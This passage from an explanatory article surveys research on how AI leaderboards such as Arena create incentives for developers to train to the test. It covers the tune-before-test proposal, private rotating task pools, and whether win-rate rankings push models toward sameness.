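3. The designer ranks the models by score, and each developer gets a reward that depends only on rank.

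A developer's payoff is:

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its extra training

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would want to change its choice while the others keep theirs. This game often has no such equilibrium. Suppose company A's model is slightly better than company B's, first place is worth 10 and second place is worth 4. If neither trains for the test, B can overtake A by spending 1 on training, and first place is worth 6 more than second. A then trains a little to get back in front. The two keep outdoing each other until first place is no longer worth the cost to B, which stops training. A no longer needs its extra training, so it stops too, and B can again overtake it at low cost.

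With more developers, the one in last place has no reason to pay for training that doesn't move it up. If it doesn't train for the test, the developer above it can stay ahead without training, and so on up the ranking. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one where nobody trains for the test. But a developer will train if overtaking the next model costs less than the higher place is worth. This is most likely when models have similar scores and one place brings a much larger reward than the place below it.

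If the game did reach an equilibrium, the ranking would put the models in the right order. Chen and colleagues therefore see the main danger as an endless race, in which developers keep spending money on the test and the ranking partly reflects who trained for it most recently. The theory doesn't cover developers who choose at random, and it assumes that each developer knows its rivals' abilities.

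### Giving every model the same preparation

In the proposed solution, called tune-before-test, the designer trains every model on the same practice material before scoring it. The first few thousand training steps on a task usually help a lot, and later ones help much less. Once every model has had the early gains, overtaking a rival takes far more work. If that work outweighs the benefit of a higher place, developers have no reason to do extra training, and the ranking follows the models' underlying ability.

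Chen and colleagues illustrated this with models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, one model needed 18 extra steps to overtake the one ranked above it. After 3,000 shared steps, changing any model's place would take at least 384,668 extra steps. Each step uses eight examples, so the designer would need 24,000 examples for the shared training, and a developer trying to move up would need about three million.

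The larger number is extrapolated from much shorter training runs, so its exact value means little. The researchers also used model size as a stand-in for ability within one family of models, and models from different companies may respond to training less predictably. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, overtaking would still be about 2,000 times harder than without the shared training.

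The method is difficult to use with closed models because the designer has to change the model. Hays and colleagues note that ranking sites may not have access to such models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company could do the shared training itself, but the designer would struggle to check that it had run exactly the agreed 3,000 steps. An auditor with access to the company's systems could supervise the training. Without such an auditor, tune-before-test is practical mainly for open-weight models.

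Votes on conversations raise a different problem, because there are no correct answers to train on. Arena could train every model on the same past votes, which would reduce the advantage of companies that had received more of them. But if voters favour long or agreeable answers, this training would teach every model to write them. The ranking would be fairer to companies but no more useful to someone who wants honest advice. Voters would also be judging specially trained versions that no customer uses.

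The theory also assumes that a model's score approaches a ceiling as training continues. On Winogrande, that ceiling is 100%. An Arena score has no fixed ceiling because it depends on how a model does against its rivals, so training might keep raising it for much longer. A simpler improvement for Arena would be to give every developer the same voting data. Developers would still compete on the ranking, but large companies would no longer start with an advantage in data.

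### Keeping the test private

Another approach is to make the test harder to prepare for. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer who knows exactly which tasks a test contains has no reason to improve at anything else. Keeping the individual questions secret doesn't solve this if the developer still knows what kinds of tasks to expect.

One proposal is for the tester to keep a private collection of tasks and choose some at random for each round. A developer who doesn't know which tasks will come up does best by preparing for all that might. If an AI that helps people write letters could be tested on layout, avoiding invented qualifications or preserving the writer's voice, working only on layout would be risky. The developer may even work on abilities the tester has no task for, if it believes they might be tested.

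This incentive depends entirely on what developers expect. If they assume that the test will cover only layout, keeping it private achieves nothing. They also learn from each round. In a simplified version of the theory, the possible loss from developers specialising grows in proportion to:

tasks seen so far / (tasks seen so far + all relevant tasks)

With 400 relevant tasks and ten revealed each week, this fraction is 20% after ten weeks and 57% after a year. The tester could reveal fewer tasks per round, but then the scores would be noisier. A better solution is to use complaints from users to find areas the test has neglected, and to keep adding tasks in those areas. In simulations, Truong and colleagues found that developers specialised most when the tester revealed many tasks and was slow to fill the gaps. They add that, by default, many benchmarks publish every task and rarely change.

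Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. After the dispute over Arena's unpublished scores, many developers might not trust a ranking whose questions they can't see. A tester could publish each set of questions after using it so that others could check the results. This would fit a system that regularly adds new tasks.

### Do rankings make models more alike?

Even a precise and honest ranking could give developers the wrong incentive. Donahue and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* that people benefit from models with different strengths, because they can use one for letters and another for code. Developers who want the highest win rate may build good all-rounders instead.

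One of their examples has two tasks and an existing model worth 5 points to users on each. A new developer can divide 12 points of quality between the tasks. Users choose a model for each task and usually pick the better one, with a probability that depends on the difference in value, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Against the existing model, they pick a new one worth 6 points on a task about 73% of the time, one worth 12 almost always and one worth 0 almost never.

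The developer could build an all-rounder worth 6 on both tasks or a specialist worth 12 on one and 0 on the other:

| New model | Average win rate | Weighted win rate, both tasks added | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder (6 and 6) | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Specialist (12 and 0) | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

An all-rounder model can have a higher win rate than a specialist even when users would be much better off with the specialist. Once a model wins nearly every vote on a task, improving it further on that task adds almost nothing to its win rate, so the developer can raise the win rate more by working on other tasks.

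Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being picked by the value of its answer. In the example, this favours the specialist. A site like Arena could calculate it by asking voters to rate the answer they chose, for instance from 1 to 10.

The ordinary win rate doesn't always favour all-rounders. With only 8 points to allocate, the developer would get a 27% win rate from an all-rounder and 48% from a specialist. The weighted version has limits too. Someone who uses a single assistant for everything would be worse off in a market full of specialists. Ratings are also less consistent than votes, and a weighted win rate could reward flattery in both the vote and the rating.

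Raman and colleagues analyzed Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 across eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Being 10 points further behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and 50th by 66%.

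But the developers didn't all end up with the same strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, consistently did better than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic did worse than expected in English. The differences between categories shrank later in the period, so developers may still be becoming more alike.

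The two papers seem to disagree about whether models become alike, largely because their assumptions differ. Both assume that developers want a high win rate. Donahue and Raghavan give a new developer a fixed amount of quality that it can put into any task equally easily. Raman and colleagues let developers choose how much to invest, and assume that some find certain abilities easier to improve than others do. A company with excellent programming data, for example, may get more from another month of work on coding than on creative writing. Such advantages can keep models different even when all developers compete in the same ranking. If all developers are equally good at improving everything, Raman and colleagues' theory also predicts that their models can end up with the same strengths.

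The Arena data doesn't show whether rankings reduce variety, because there is no comparison with a world where developers competed on something else. Raman and colleagues don't claim that Arena caused the patterns they found. Models could have differed even more from one another if Arena had used a weighted win rate.

The eight categories are also too broad to show whether models' writing is becoming more similar. Two models could differ in their scores for coding and creative writing but still produce nearly the same cover letter. Researchers could test this by giving the leading models the same applicants' details each year and measuring how similar the letters are.
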